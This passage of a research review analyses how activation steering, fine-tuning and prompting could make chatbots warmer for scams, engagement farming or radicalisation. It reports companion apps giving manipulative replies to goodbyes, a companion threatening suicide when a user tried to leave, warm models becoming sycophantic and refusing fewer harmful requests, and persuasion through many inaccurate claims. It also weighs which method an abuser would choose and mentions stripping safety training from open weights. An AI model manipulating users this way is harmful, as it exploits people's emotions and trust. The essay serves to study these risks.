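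The best evidence that steering resists such pressure comes from Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*. They trained their interventions on pairs of replies, one with a given concept and one without, rather than averaging activations. Steering one way taught the model to prefer the reply with the concept, and steering the other way taught it to prefer the reply without. They then steered Google's Gemma models to avoid mentioning a concept and used adversarial prompts to try to break the restriction. The prompts overcame written instructions but not the trained steering. The concepts were mostly topics, such as words related to apple trees, so the result may not carry over fully to a tone of voice. It is still relevant to a suspicious victim who types "drop the act", because there too, the user's text works against a setting the operator chose.

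Fine-tuning should share some of this advantage, because it also leaves no instruction for the user to override. But users may still be able to get around fine-tuned behavior. Safety training is a form of fine-tuning, and people regularly bypass it with cleverly worded prompts.

Steering can also make a prompt harder to override. *How Language Models Choose Sides* describes steering a model towards obeying the system prompt over the user. When the system prompt asked for a reply starting with "Hello" and the user wanted "Greetings", the steered model started with "Hello". However, the rest of the reply was shorter than usual and began by claiming that the model couldn't engage in conversation, which would not help someone trying to exploit users.

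### Why steering is unreliable

In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested steering on the Llama 2 7B chat model, using 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about a different behaviour. Steering made the intended answers more likely on average, but it made them less likely on about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50%, depending on the behaviour.

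Braun and colleagues built steering vectors from seven kinds of prompt. The vectors often pointed in quite different directions, yet they all succeeded and failed on the same behaviours. In a longer treatment of these experiments, Braun attributes the failures to the method's simplicity. A steering vector applies the same straight-line shift to every input, but some behaviours do not lie along a straight line inside the model.

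Two measurements taken before steering help predict whether it will work. The first is directional agreement. For each pair of examples, one with the behaviour and one without, researchers subtract one set of activations from the other and check whether the difference points the same way as the steering vector. They use cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. Braun and colleagues found that steering had larger effects and fewer reversals when directional agreement was higher.

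The second is how well the two groups of activations separate, for which Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, use a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = |v|² / (s₊ + s₋)

Here |v| is the length of the steering vector, and s₊ and s₋ are the variances of the activations with and without the behaviour, summed over all components. The ratio is high when the two groups are far apart compared with the spread within each group.

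The toy model from the previous section illustrates both measurements. Its warm passages were (4, 1, 2) and (2, 3, 2), its neutral ones were (1, 2, 1) and (1, 2, 3), and the vector was (2, 0, 0). The variances are 2 and 1, so the ratio is 4/3, or about 1.3. If we pair the passages in order, the differences are (3, −1, 1) and (1, 1, −1), whose cosine similarities with the vector are 0.90 and 0.58. If the warm passages had instead been (5, 0, 2) and (1, 4, 2), their average and the vector would be the same, but the ratio would fall to 4/9, or about 0.4. The second pair would then differ by (0, 2, −1), which is at a right angle to the vector, so adding (2, 0, 0) would not reproduce any of what made that passage warm.

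Across six models and 38 datasets, the ratio correlated at 0.76 with how strongly steering shifted the model's answers. To find out why, Bhattarai and Alhanai created artificial activations in which they knew the true direction of the behaviour. There, the ratio correlated at 0.91 with how closely the computed vector matched that direction. So a high ratio probably means the researcher has found the right direction, though this evidence is correlational and the tests on real models were all multiple-choice.

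Bas and Novak found no such relationship, with a correlation of −0.045 between the gap separating the two groups and the success of steering across 50 behaviours. As they describe it, they measured the size of the gap without dividing by the spread, which could explain the conflict. In the toy model, both versions have the same gap and differ only in spread. Bas and Novak also scored free text, where steering can fail in more ways than on a multiple-choice question.

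Some traits may have no usable direction in a model's activations. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) studied two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, which switched from a correct answer to a wrong one over 40% of the time when the user objected. The researchers looked for a direction that separated the cases where the model switched from those where it kept its answer. They scored each candidate by the chance that it would rank a random case of switching above a random case of keeping the answer, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

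The direction they tested scored up to 0.81 in one model and 0.71 in the other on the same questions they had used to find it. On new questions the scores dropped to 0.58 and 0.55, well below the 0.70 they had set in advance as the minimum for a usable direction. The same procedure scored a perfect 1 at detecting whether the user had objected, so the method was sound. Larger models may differ, and Sofroniew and colleagues did change sycophancy in Claude with emotion vectors. Even so, a claim to have found a "trust" or "compliance" vector deserves little weight until someone has tested the vector on new examples.

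Emotional tone is probably easier to steer than most other targets, since steering towards joy and fear has worked well in several models. But Wang and colleagues could hardly steer one Qwen model towards anger or fear, so an abuser can't count on a method that worked on another model.

### Side effects of a change in tone

All three methods can change more than the tone. The most thorough evidence concerns fine-tuning. Ibrahim and colleagues trained five models to be warmer: Llama 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B and GPT-4o. They had GPT-4o rewrite ordinary chatbot replies in a warmer style while keeping the facts the same, and human raters confirmed that the trained models sounded warmer. They then tested each model before and after on four sets of questions with checkable answers. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, and the warm models made more errors on every set:

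| Test | Rise in errors (pp) |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge (MedQA) | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories (Disinfo) | 5.4 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 4.9 |

The average rise was 7.4 points, but it was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. In the paper's example, a user who is feeling down says they think the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathizes and agrees.

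Fine-tuning in general doesn't seem to be the cause, because three of the models, when trained the same way on cold, terse replies, did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest scored lower on knowledge, so a developer who ran only those tests would miss the problem.

A system prompt asking for warmth had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect. In the worst cases, where the user stated a wrong belief, accuracy still fell by 14 points in Qwen and 12 in the larger Llama. Ibrahim and colleagues did not test steering, but the "loving" vector made Claude more sycophantic, which suggests that steering can have a similar effect.

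Steering towards joy or anger has its own side effects. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that both made Llama 3.1 8B less likely to correct a false statement in a question. Steering towards joy also made it refuse fewer harmful requests, as did a prompt asking for joy. The warm models, by contrast, refused as often as the originals. Steering towards anger made the model's language more toxic but made it better at protecting private information, perhaps because it gave shorter replies and refused more often.

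Emotion steering seems to shift a model's politics less. In *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues gave steered models the questionnaire that German voters use to compare their views with the parties' positions. In Mistral 7B, pleasant emotions pushed answers on single policies to the left and unpleasant ones to the right, but the ranking of the parties stayed the same in all 84 steered conditions. Two other models, from the Qwen and Gemma families, gave fixed answers to about nine in ten questions. An extremist could hardly rely on an emotion vector to give a model an ideology, and would have to use a prompt or fine-tuning instead.

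### Which method an abuser would choose

A prompt would be enough for most scams. The messages are short, the text has to be fluent, and the story depends on names and details that a steering vector can't provide. If a closed model refuses to help, open weights matter a great deal, because the scammer can give the same prompt to an open-weight model that someone has stripped of its safety training, without needing to steer it.

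The case for steering is stronger when a persona has to stay consistent for weeks and under awkward questions, as in a romance scam or a recruitment effort, but fine-tuning is also a strong option there. A fine-tuned model writes more fluently than a steered one, should also be hard to talk out of its persona, and can learn a backstory or an ideology along with the tone. It can also be trained directly to persuade. An operator who can afford a few thousand examples and some rented GPUs would usually have good reason to prefer fine-tuning.

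Steering makes the most sense for someone who already runs an open-weight model, wants to change its manner rather than its knowledge, and needs to adjust the amount often. That fits a companion app tuning its warmth for engagement better than a criminal. Steering could also suit a scammer who has a ready-made vector for a popular model, since the hard part would already be done. Better methods may make steering practical in more cases. Wu and colleagues' trained interventions still trailed prompting at introducing a concept, but by much less than earlier steering methods did.

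## Measuring effects on users of warm, relationship-seeking chatbots

Companion apps are the most plausible place for steering, but a warmer chatbot helps their operators only if it changes how users feel or behave. Kirk and colleagues, mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested whether it does between April and June 2025. They steered an open-weight model to be either more or less friend-like and had about 3,500 British adults talk to it, more than half of them every weekday for a month.

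### Making and checking the vector

The researchers began with thousands of test conversations in which language models had written two replies to the same message, one relationship-seeking and one distant. Instead of averaging activations over these replies, they trained a vector for Llama 3.1 70B directly on how it changed the model's output. In simplified form, the training uses this measure:

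Δ = log(p₊(warm) / p(warm)) − log(p₊(distant) / p(distant))

Here p is the probability that the unsteered model would write a given reply, and p₊ is the probability after adding the vector. If adding the vector doubles the probability of the warm reply and halves the probability of the distant one, Δ is log 2 − log ½, or about 1.4. Training adjusts the vector so that Δ is high when the vector is added and low when it is subtracted, so the same vector can make the model warmer or colder. Kirk and colleagues trained 32 candidate vectors on eight data-centre GPUs, far more hardware than averaging requires, and kept the one that best balanced changing the tone with keeping the text coherent.

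The researchers settled on steering strengths of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At −1 the chatbot was cold and formal, at 0 it was the ordinary model, and at 1 it joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed a personal interest in the user.

In a calibration study, 297 people rated conversations at different steering strengths on scales such as cold to warm and tool to friend. Ratings of relationship-seeking rose linearly with steering strength, while ratings of coherence showed no significant trend. By contrast, the strongest steering used by Diallo and colleagues made text harder to read.

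The researchers also simulated users who asked the chatbot to change its manner partway through a conversation. On a scale from 1 to 10, the steered model's manner shifted by less than 0.25 points, while prompted models' manner shifted by about 4. Compared with the test by Wu and colleagues, this is more direct evidence that steering can keep a model's tone stable when users try to change it. However, the simulation used steering strengths of ±1.5, outside the range that participants in the main trials encountered.

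The vector's one large side effect was to raise the model's sycophancy score, from 37% at a strength of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5. Ibrahim and colleagues had found a similar effect from fine-tuning for warmth. Participants with a warmer chatbot therefore also had a more agreeable one, and the trials cannot separate the effects of the two traits.

### The two trials

The main trial had 2,028 participants, chosen to match the UK population in age, gender and race. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the five strengths. They also assigned half to talk about emotional topics, such as health and relationships, and half to debate government policy. Half had a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. Each conversation lasted 5 to 10 minutes. Participants rated the chatbot after every conversation and every Friday answered questions about their attachment to it. About nine in ten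 finished the month.

In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered a survey about a month later. This helped show which effects depended on repeated contact.

The main analysis compares the two positive strengths with the two negative ones. These are the average differences in the month-long trial, on scales from 0 to 100:

| What participants reported | Difference (pp) |
|---|---|
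| The chatbot is engaging | +7.4 |
| The chatbot is likeable | +5.4 |
| The chatbot is helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| I feel sad that this week's conversations are over | +6.0 |
| It understands me, and I feel connected to it | +10.3 |
| I rely on it | +2.7 |
| I feel comfortable telling it personal things | +2.5 |
| It is more like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| I will seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
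| AI assistants seem conscious | +11.0 |
| AI assistants are conscious | +4.9 |

Most of these differences were modest. Even where the difference was largest, participants on average still saw the chatbot as more of a tool than a friend. They enjoyed the warm chatbot more but did not find it more useful.

The relationship-seeking chatbot's appeal wore off quickly. In the first session, participants rated it 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding one. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk by 62%, to about 4 points. Roughly half of that change came from people tiring of the relationship-seeking chatbot, and the other half from growing fonder of the relationship-avoiding one.

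Engagement, attachment, seeing the chatbot as a friend and wanting future companionship all peaked at a warmth strength of 0.5 and were lower at 1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. An operator who turned the warmth up to the maximum would therefore get less engagement and attachment than one who stopped at 0.5.

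Participants' wellbeing did not improve. After a month, the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding groups had the same emotional health, and their social health differed by 0.04 standard deviations, which was not significant. The margins of error rule out an effect of more than about a tenth of a standard deviation in either direction, at least for an average person over one month. The warm chatbot put people in a slightly better mood right after a conversation, but this benefit also shrank. Discussing emotional matters left people with slightly worse emotional health at the end of the month than debating policy did.

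Nearly all of this evidence is self-reported, and the one measure of behaviour only partly supports it. For that measure, the researchers told participants at the end that the servers would shut down, then let them choose between saying goodbye to the chatbot and finishing immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, but 44% did it. The odds were twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single session, though the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two trials. Goodbyes were most common with the moderately warm chatbot, but many people also said goodbye to the coldest one, and the overall difference between warm and cold was not significant.

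### Liking and wanting

Kirk and colleagues interpret these results using a distinction from addiction research between "liking", the pleasure someone gets from an experience, and "wanting", the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually go together, but one can occur without the other, as when a gambler no longer enjoys playing but cannot stop.

The trial measured liking as the average of daily likeability and engagement ratings, and wanting as a weekly rating of how sad participants were that the conversations were over. Engagement ratings for the relationship-seeking chatbot fell slightly each session. Sadness rose by about 1.9 points a week across all groups, and somewhat faster with warmer chatbots. Participants also felt less understood as the weeks went on. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025), a talk by an AI Security Institute researcher, summarises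 this as people seeking more AI companionship even as they enjoyed it less.

That slightly overstates the data. The trial measured sadness and stated intentions, not whether anyone later sought out a companion. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so some of it may be ordinary regret at something ending rather than a craving built up over the month.

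### The number needed to harm

Averages can hide a minority who react badly, so Kirk and colleagues also classified participants by whether their liking and wanting of the chatbot rose or fell over the month. Both rose for 45% of participants and both fell for 18%. Another 14% liked the chatbot more while wanting it less. The remaining 23% wanted it more while liking it less, which the researchers call a signal of dependency.

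To show how much steering changed this, they used a measure from epidemiology, the number needed to harm. It is the number of people who must be exposed to something for one additional person to be affected:

NNH = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without exposure)

For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more would show the pattern. This is a risk difference of about 4.35 percentage points, or about 4,350 more people per 100,000 users.

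The number fell to 11 when the researchers compared people who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking chatbot to people who discussed political topics with a relationship-avoiding one. That is about 9,090 more people per 100,000. This comparison is closer to how people use companion apps, but it changes the topic as well as the tone. Emotional topics alone had a number of 23, so the choice of topic mattered about as much as the steering.

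The word "dependency" makes these figures sound worse than they are. The pattern is not a diagnosis, since no clinician assessed the participants, and people could fit it without being harmed. The main classification uses only the direction of change, so it groups someone whose liking fell very slightly while their sadness rose very slightly with someone in real distress.

The pattern was also common without warmth. The paper's odds ratios imply that about 21% of people showed it with the cold chatbot and 25% with the warm one. In the comparison that includes topics, the shares are about 18% and 27%. Most people who showed the pattern with a warm chatbot would probably have shown it with a cold one. The evidence for an effect of tone alone is fairly weak (p = 0.025 on a one-sided test, which is easier to pass than the usual two-sided test). The evidence for the combination of tone and topic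 is stronger (p = 0.002).

### How warm ordinary chatbots already are

All of these comparisons are with a chatbot that Kirk and colleagues deliberately made cold. They left the unsteered model out of the main comparison because participants could easily change its manner through conversation. That makes sense for an experiment on warmth, but an abuser would be choosing between a steered chatbot and an ordinary one, which is not cold.

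The researchers measured the warmth of existing models by giving 100 test messages to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. An AI judge scored the replies for relationship-seeking from 1 to 10, and the researchers matched these scores to those of their steered Llama at each steering strength. The median model from 2025 matched a strength of 0.28, with an uncertainty range of 0.22 to 0.39. This is more than halfway from the unsteered Llama to the strength that had the greatest effect on people.

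The scores had been rising by 0.95 points a year. In a similar test, one full unit of steering raised the score by 2.39 points, so going from 0.28 to 0.5 would add about half a point. If the trend has continued, typical models would have gained that half point in about six months, and may now be as warm as the most effective chatbot in the trial without any steering. This is a rough estimate because it relies on AI judges and assumes that equal scores affect people equally.

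The figure of 4,350 extra people per 100,000 compares a warm chatbot with a cold one. The change from a typical chatbot to a steered one is much smaller and probably has a smaller effect, and strong steering could go past the point where the effect peaks. The trial therefore gives more reason to worry about how ordinary products behave by default than about what steering could add.

Developers often train models on people's preferences after a single conversation, when a warm chatbot has its biggest advantage. Kirk and colleagues suggest that this may have made models warmer. An app operator who tested different levels of warmth for only a day or two would likewise overestimate how much users would enjoy the warmest version a month later.

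### Evidence from outside the trials

Other research on wellbeing is mixed, and little of it isolates the effect of warmth. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), 306 people stopped using AI assistants for two weeks while 319 kept using them. Those who stopped became slightly less lonely and spent more time with other people. But they had mostly been using AI for practical tasks, so the change may be due to the time AI took up rather than any bond with it.

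*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a popular companion app, for about a year. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because those users had less contact with people. But only 439 of the 1,182 people in the first survey answered the second. The study was also observational, so the link may exist because unhappy people were more likely to keep using the app.

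De Freitas and colleagues, however, cite their own earlier finding that companion chatbots reduce loneliness. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming. This result is a reason for caution when comparing companion chatbots to addictive drugs.

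The distress some users feel on losing a companion is easier to document. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports on a study in which some users grieved when an update changed their companion's personality. Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) describes users who felt an "emotional void" after China banned AI services that lead to emotional dependence. These people chose their companions and had often used them for a long time, so they may be much more attached than paid trial participants. Neither report shows how common such grief is.

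### Apps that discourage users from leaving

Kirk and colleagues fixed the length of the conversations and paid people to return, so their trials cannot show whether a warmer chatbot keeps users talking for longer, which is the aim of engagement farming. The researchers did test whether the chatbot could persuade participants to continue with the study, but are saving those results for another paper.

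De Freitas and colleagues measured time directly. They also found that five apps gave manipulative replies to 37% of goodbyes, which De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette in *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) was much more than the team had expected. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. A sixth app, Flourish, gave no such replies. It is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and it sold no premium extras, so business models may help explain which apps use these tactics.

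To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye, then gave them either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with one of the same manipulative replies or a neutral one, and said how likely they would be to stop using the app:

| Reply to the goodbye | Extra seconds | Extra messages | Intention to quit (0–100) |
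|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint of something more to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretending to hold the user back | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressing the user for an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complaint that it is too soon to go | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Guilt about abandoning the chatbot | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

The 14-fold increase in engagement is relative to a low baseline, since people sent almost no messages after a neutral farewell. As the table shows, even the most effective reply added only three or four messages and less than a minute and a half. The gain might still be worthwhile for an app with millions of users. Among participants who sent another message after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and many were just being polite.

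The emotional replies worked least well for the company. Guilt kept people for the shortest time of the five tactics and made them much more likely to say they would quit. Hinting that the chatbot had more to say kept people longest and did not raise their intention to quit. The risk of annoying users therefore does little to restrain an app that relies on curiosity. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are not very good at noticing when this tactic manipulates them.

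The hint also did not depend on a relationship to work. It worked as well after 5 minutes of conversation as after 15, though neither is long enough to show what happens after months of attachment.

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion, 13 of whom shared parts of their chat histories. The companions ended nearly every turn with a question, asked for reassurance and said they needed the user. When one man mentioned that he was tired of studying, his companion replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. Another participant had decided to delete her app after her exams, but the companion's farewell made her doubt the decision.

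In the most extreme case, a companion chatbot threatened to kill itself if the user left. A member of the public had based the companion on a mentally ill character from a book, so a written persona may have been enough to produce the threat. The study had only 16 volunteers, some of whom the researchers approached because they had posted about their relationships online, so it provides little evidence of how often such behavior occurs.

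### Tuning for retention and charging by the message

Companies can also make a chatbot hard to leave without choosing any emotion for it to express. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe how the companion app Chai did this with GPT-J, an open-weight model with 6 billion parameters. The chatbot drafted several replies to each message. A second model scored the drafts by how likely the user was to keep talking, and the app sent the highest-scoring one. The second model had learned from a dataset of 50 million conversation extracts, which recorded whether users had continued, asked for a different reply or given a good rating.

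In tests on Chai's own users, this made conversations up to 70% longer and increased the share of new users who were still active after a month by more than 30%. The company compared groups of at least 10,000 new users, so the tests are stronger evidence of commercial value than any survey. They do not show that the selected replies were warmer or manipulative. Two years later, Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative goodbyes among the five apps that used them, though its system may have changed completely by then.

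The business does not require AI. *Inside the Matrix* (Shiel, 2026), an investigation for the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, describes dating sites where people play the companion. Maria, a 51-year-old woman in Cyprus, spent nearly two years on one of them, AmoLatina, with a man who called her his soulmate. The site charged her each time she replied to a message, clicked on a photo or opened a video, while people with profiles like his used it for free and kept paying members engaged. She discovered that the relationship was fake, and the people behind two more profiles then manipulated her in the same way.

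Such a site, which is close to romance fraud, earns more from each additional message than an app with a flat subscription does, so the three or four messages that a well-timed hint produces would add meaningful revenue. A chatbot could also do the work at a fraction of the cost of a person, using only a prompt.

### How much steering would add to engagement farming

None of this research identifies a product that uses activation steering. De Freitas and colleagues say they do not know whether the manipulative goodbyes come from the way companies optimise their models, from prompts or from fine-tuning. Chai's published method selects among finished replies and does not change the model's activations. Chai did have the access that steering requires, since it was already running an open-weight model.

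An operator would have little reason to steer a chatbot's emotional tone with a fixed vector. The most effective tactic for delaying a goodbye is a particular message at a particular moment, which an operator can get with a written instruction but not with a fixed vector. To increase engagement over weeks, an operator can use data from users to select replies, as Chai did, without guessing which emotion works. If the operator only wants a warm chatbot, a typical model's warmth is already close to the most effective level.

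Steering's finer control might matter because the effects peak at a moderate level. In tests by Kirk and colleagues, one unit of steering changed the tone 3 times as much as an equivalent change in the prompt did with GPT-4o, and 1.3 times as much as with Claude. The steered model was different from the prompted ones, so some of that gap may come from the models rather than the method. Users would also find it harder to talk a steered companion out of its manner, but existing companions can already be hard to redirect. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants repeatedly told her companion to stop turning their conversations towards sex, and it carried on.

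Engagement farming is therefore the best documented of the three abuses and probably the one a ban on steering would affect least. Changing this judgement would take a trial that compares a steered companion chatbot with a well-prompted one and lets people stop using it whenever they like.

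## Judging whether emotional appeals persuade or radicalise

A companion app can profit from users who enjoy its company, but a scammer or an extremist needs people to believe or do something. The evidence mostly suggests that a more emotional chatbot would not be better at changing opinions, because factual claims persuade people more than emotion does. Emotional appeals seem to work about as well as most other approaches at getting people to act.

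### Changing people's minds

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) is one of the largest studies of AI persuasion, covering 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model that tried to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

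Each model received one of eight instructions at random. The simplest was just to be as persuasive as possible, and it moved opinions by 8.3 points. An instruction to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points, 27% more. Two instructions did worse than the simplest one. These were moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens without judging and invites people to talk about their experiences. Of the eight, deep canvassing is probably the closest to the attentive manner of a relationship-seeking chatbot.

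The researchers then counted the checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations. Each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Across the eight instructions, the correlation between the number of claims and persuasiveness was 0.76, although the margin of error is very wide (0.05 to 0.99). The claims did not have to be true, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

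Training increased persuasion by up to 51%, more than instructions did. The successful method was reply selection like Chai's, in which a scoring model predicted how far each of at least 12 drafts would shift the user's opinion. It raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a good laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger closed model. Fine-tuning on 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no significant difference.

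For someone who holds a model's weights, selecting replies with a scoring model is a serious alternative to steering, because it has a measured effect on people's opinions and no emotion vector does. However, the scoring model was trained on 56,283 conversations in which participants had reported their opinions, and few criminals could collect similar data.

### Why AI beats expert persuaders

AI has out-persuaded skilled people in text conversations, which would be surprising if emotional connection mattered most. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 6,923 people chatted with either an AI model or a human persuader. The AI moved opinions by about 13 points, compared with 8.3 for elite debaters, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 4.7 for untrained members of the public. The debaters had all reached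 at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. None of the 275 debaters and members of the public in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

The researchers then limited the AI to messages of about 50 words, sent after a delay of about 90 seconds, to match the debaters. Its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. The number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, while their sense of being understood fell by only 7. Participants also found the slower AI more human. This suggests that the AI had been winning through the volume of information it supplied, though the limit changed the length, speed and content of its messages at once.

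Human persuaders who relied on emotion or rapport did no better than those who relied on facts. In 71% of the human-led conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts. They chose their own approach, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but the result agrees with the experiment on instructions.

In the same study, participants were hardly any more likely to feel that their partner had lied when more of its claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). An operator who wants to deceive people could therefore do more harm with a prompt that asks for a stream of plausible claims than with a vector that makes each claim sound heartfelt.

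Five to ten months after one conversation, the AI's effect on people's opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the earlier experiments with GPT-4o, about 40% of the effect remained after a month. These studies do not show whether the effects would add up over repeated conversations, such as those a recruiter or companion app could have with the same person every day.

AI does not always persuade people. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025), 266 people either read a statement on a controversial topic or debated the topic with a chatbot. Their opinions barely changed, while the chatbot moved towards the user's position. This is a particular problem for anyone trying to persuade through warmth, because warmth tends to make models more sycophantic, and a chatbot that gives in to users who disagree with it will not change their minds.

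### Getting people to act

Abusers want to change what people do as well as what they think. A scam succeeds when someone sends money, and a recruiter eventually needs people to act. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured what 14,779 British adults did after a conversation with a model. The model tried to get them to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty or the treatment of pigs. To sign, they had to go to a separate page and enter a name and email address.

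In the first experiment, people who had talked to the persuasive model were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had chatted with a model about something neutral. In the second, the difference was 19.7 points. The second experiment also compared eight strategies, including one the researchers call Emotional Activation, which used vivid imagery and talk of injustice to arouse empathy and moral outrage:

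| Strategy | Rise in petition signing (pp) |
|---|---|
| A mixture of all the strategies, chosen by the model | 23.7 |
| Planning when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Asking for gradually larger commitments | 20.6 |
| Emotional Activation | between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Facts about the issue | 16.2 |

The three strategies missing from the table fell in the same range as Emotional Activation: appealing to the person's self-image, having them imagine regretting inaction, and explaining what a signature would achieve. Since the overall average was 19.7, these four strategies must have averaged about 19. An emotional appeal therefore probably did slightly better than giving facts about the issue and slightly worse than helping people plan. Participants' reports suggest that the emotional appeals did stir their emotions, so a failure to do so does not explain the middling result.

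Presenting facts about the issue changed attitudes more than any other strategy but was the least effective at getting signatures. More generally, how much a version of the chatbot changed people's attitudes did not predict how many of them it got to sign. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. With so few versions to compare, the researchers could have missed a moderate link. But how much people said they had learned correlated strongly with attitude change (0.87 in the first experiment) and not with signing (−0.15), which makes it more likely that attitude change and signing depend on different things.

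This limits what anyone can conclude from the research on opinions. The finding that facts beat emotion may not apply to a scam, where the victim's opinion matters less than the payment. Still, the petition experiments give little evidence that emotional appeals work especially well. Even the worst strategy raised signing by 16.2 points, and the best did only 7.5 points better. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that getting people into a conversation may be harder than choosing the right technique. Warmth might help with that, since participants in the steering trial found the warm chatbot much more engaging at first. The petition experiments cannot show whether it would, because the researchers paid everyone to take part.

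### Appeals for charity

Donations are a closer proxy for fraud than petition signatures, because people give up money. In the final experiment of the study on expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues compared an AI model with canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with people who had a neutral conversation, those who talked to the canvassers gave 6.6p more and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3p more.

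The AI had instructions to explain what a donation would achieve in practice, but participants rated it higher than the canvassers on arousing emotion and on all six other methods of persuasion the researchers asked about. People who feel convinced may give high ratings for everything, or concrete facts about children in need may themselves be moving. Either way, a fact-based appeal can also be emotional, so a simple contrast between the two will sometimes mislead. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

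AI has a much smaller advantage in written appeals. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed about 1,300 Americans short social media posts for six cancer charities and let them divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Participants gave an average of 14.2% of the bonus in response to posts by GPT-4.5, compared with 12.7% for posts by people trained in behavioural science. In a second experiment, the figures were 13.3% for the model and 10.5% for ordinary people competing for a prize. Both differences are less than a third of a cent per post.

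The model's posts contained more positive emotion and more moral language than the human ones, but they also used longer words and a more varied vocabulary, and were harder to read. The researchers did not vary any of these features separately, so the study cannot show whether emotion or any other feature brought in the extra money.

### Changing only the tone

A better test would keep the arguments the same and change only how emotional they sound. Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) came close in *The Bots of Persuasion*, where they prompted GPT-4o to play eight fundraisers for a fictional wildlife charity. Each fundraiser was either optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational in its reasoning. All eight started with the same basic information about the charity but could add to it when answering questions. After a three-minute chat, each of the 360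 participants decided how much of a notional €10 to donate.

Donations did not differ significantly between the emotional and rational chatbots. People saw the emotional one as less competent and felt that dealing with it was riskier. The experiment had about 180 people in each group, so it could have missed a small effect. Participants were also giving away notional money, which is easier than giving away their own.

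People who talked to a pessimistic chatbot felt worse afterwards and trusted it slightly less, yet they tended to donate more. The difference in donations was small and of borderline statistical significance, so the finding needs to be replicated. If it holds up, a chatbot could get money out of people by lowering their mood, even as they trust it less. Across the whole study, though, people who trusted the chatbot more or felt closer to it gave more. This is only a correlation, and people already inclined to give may have warmed to the chatbot for that reason.

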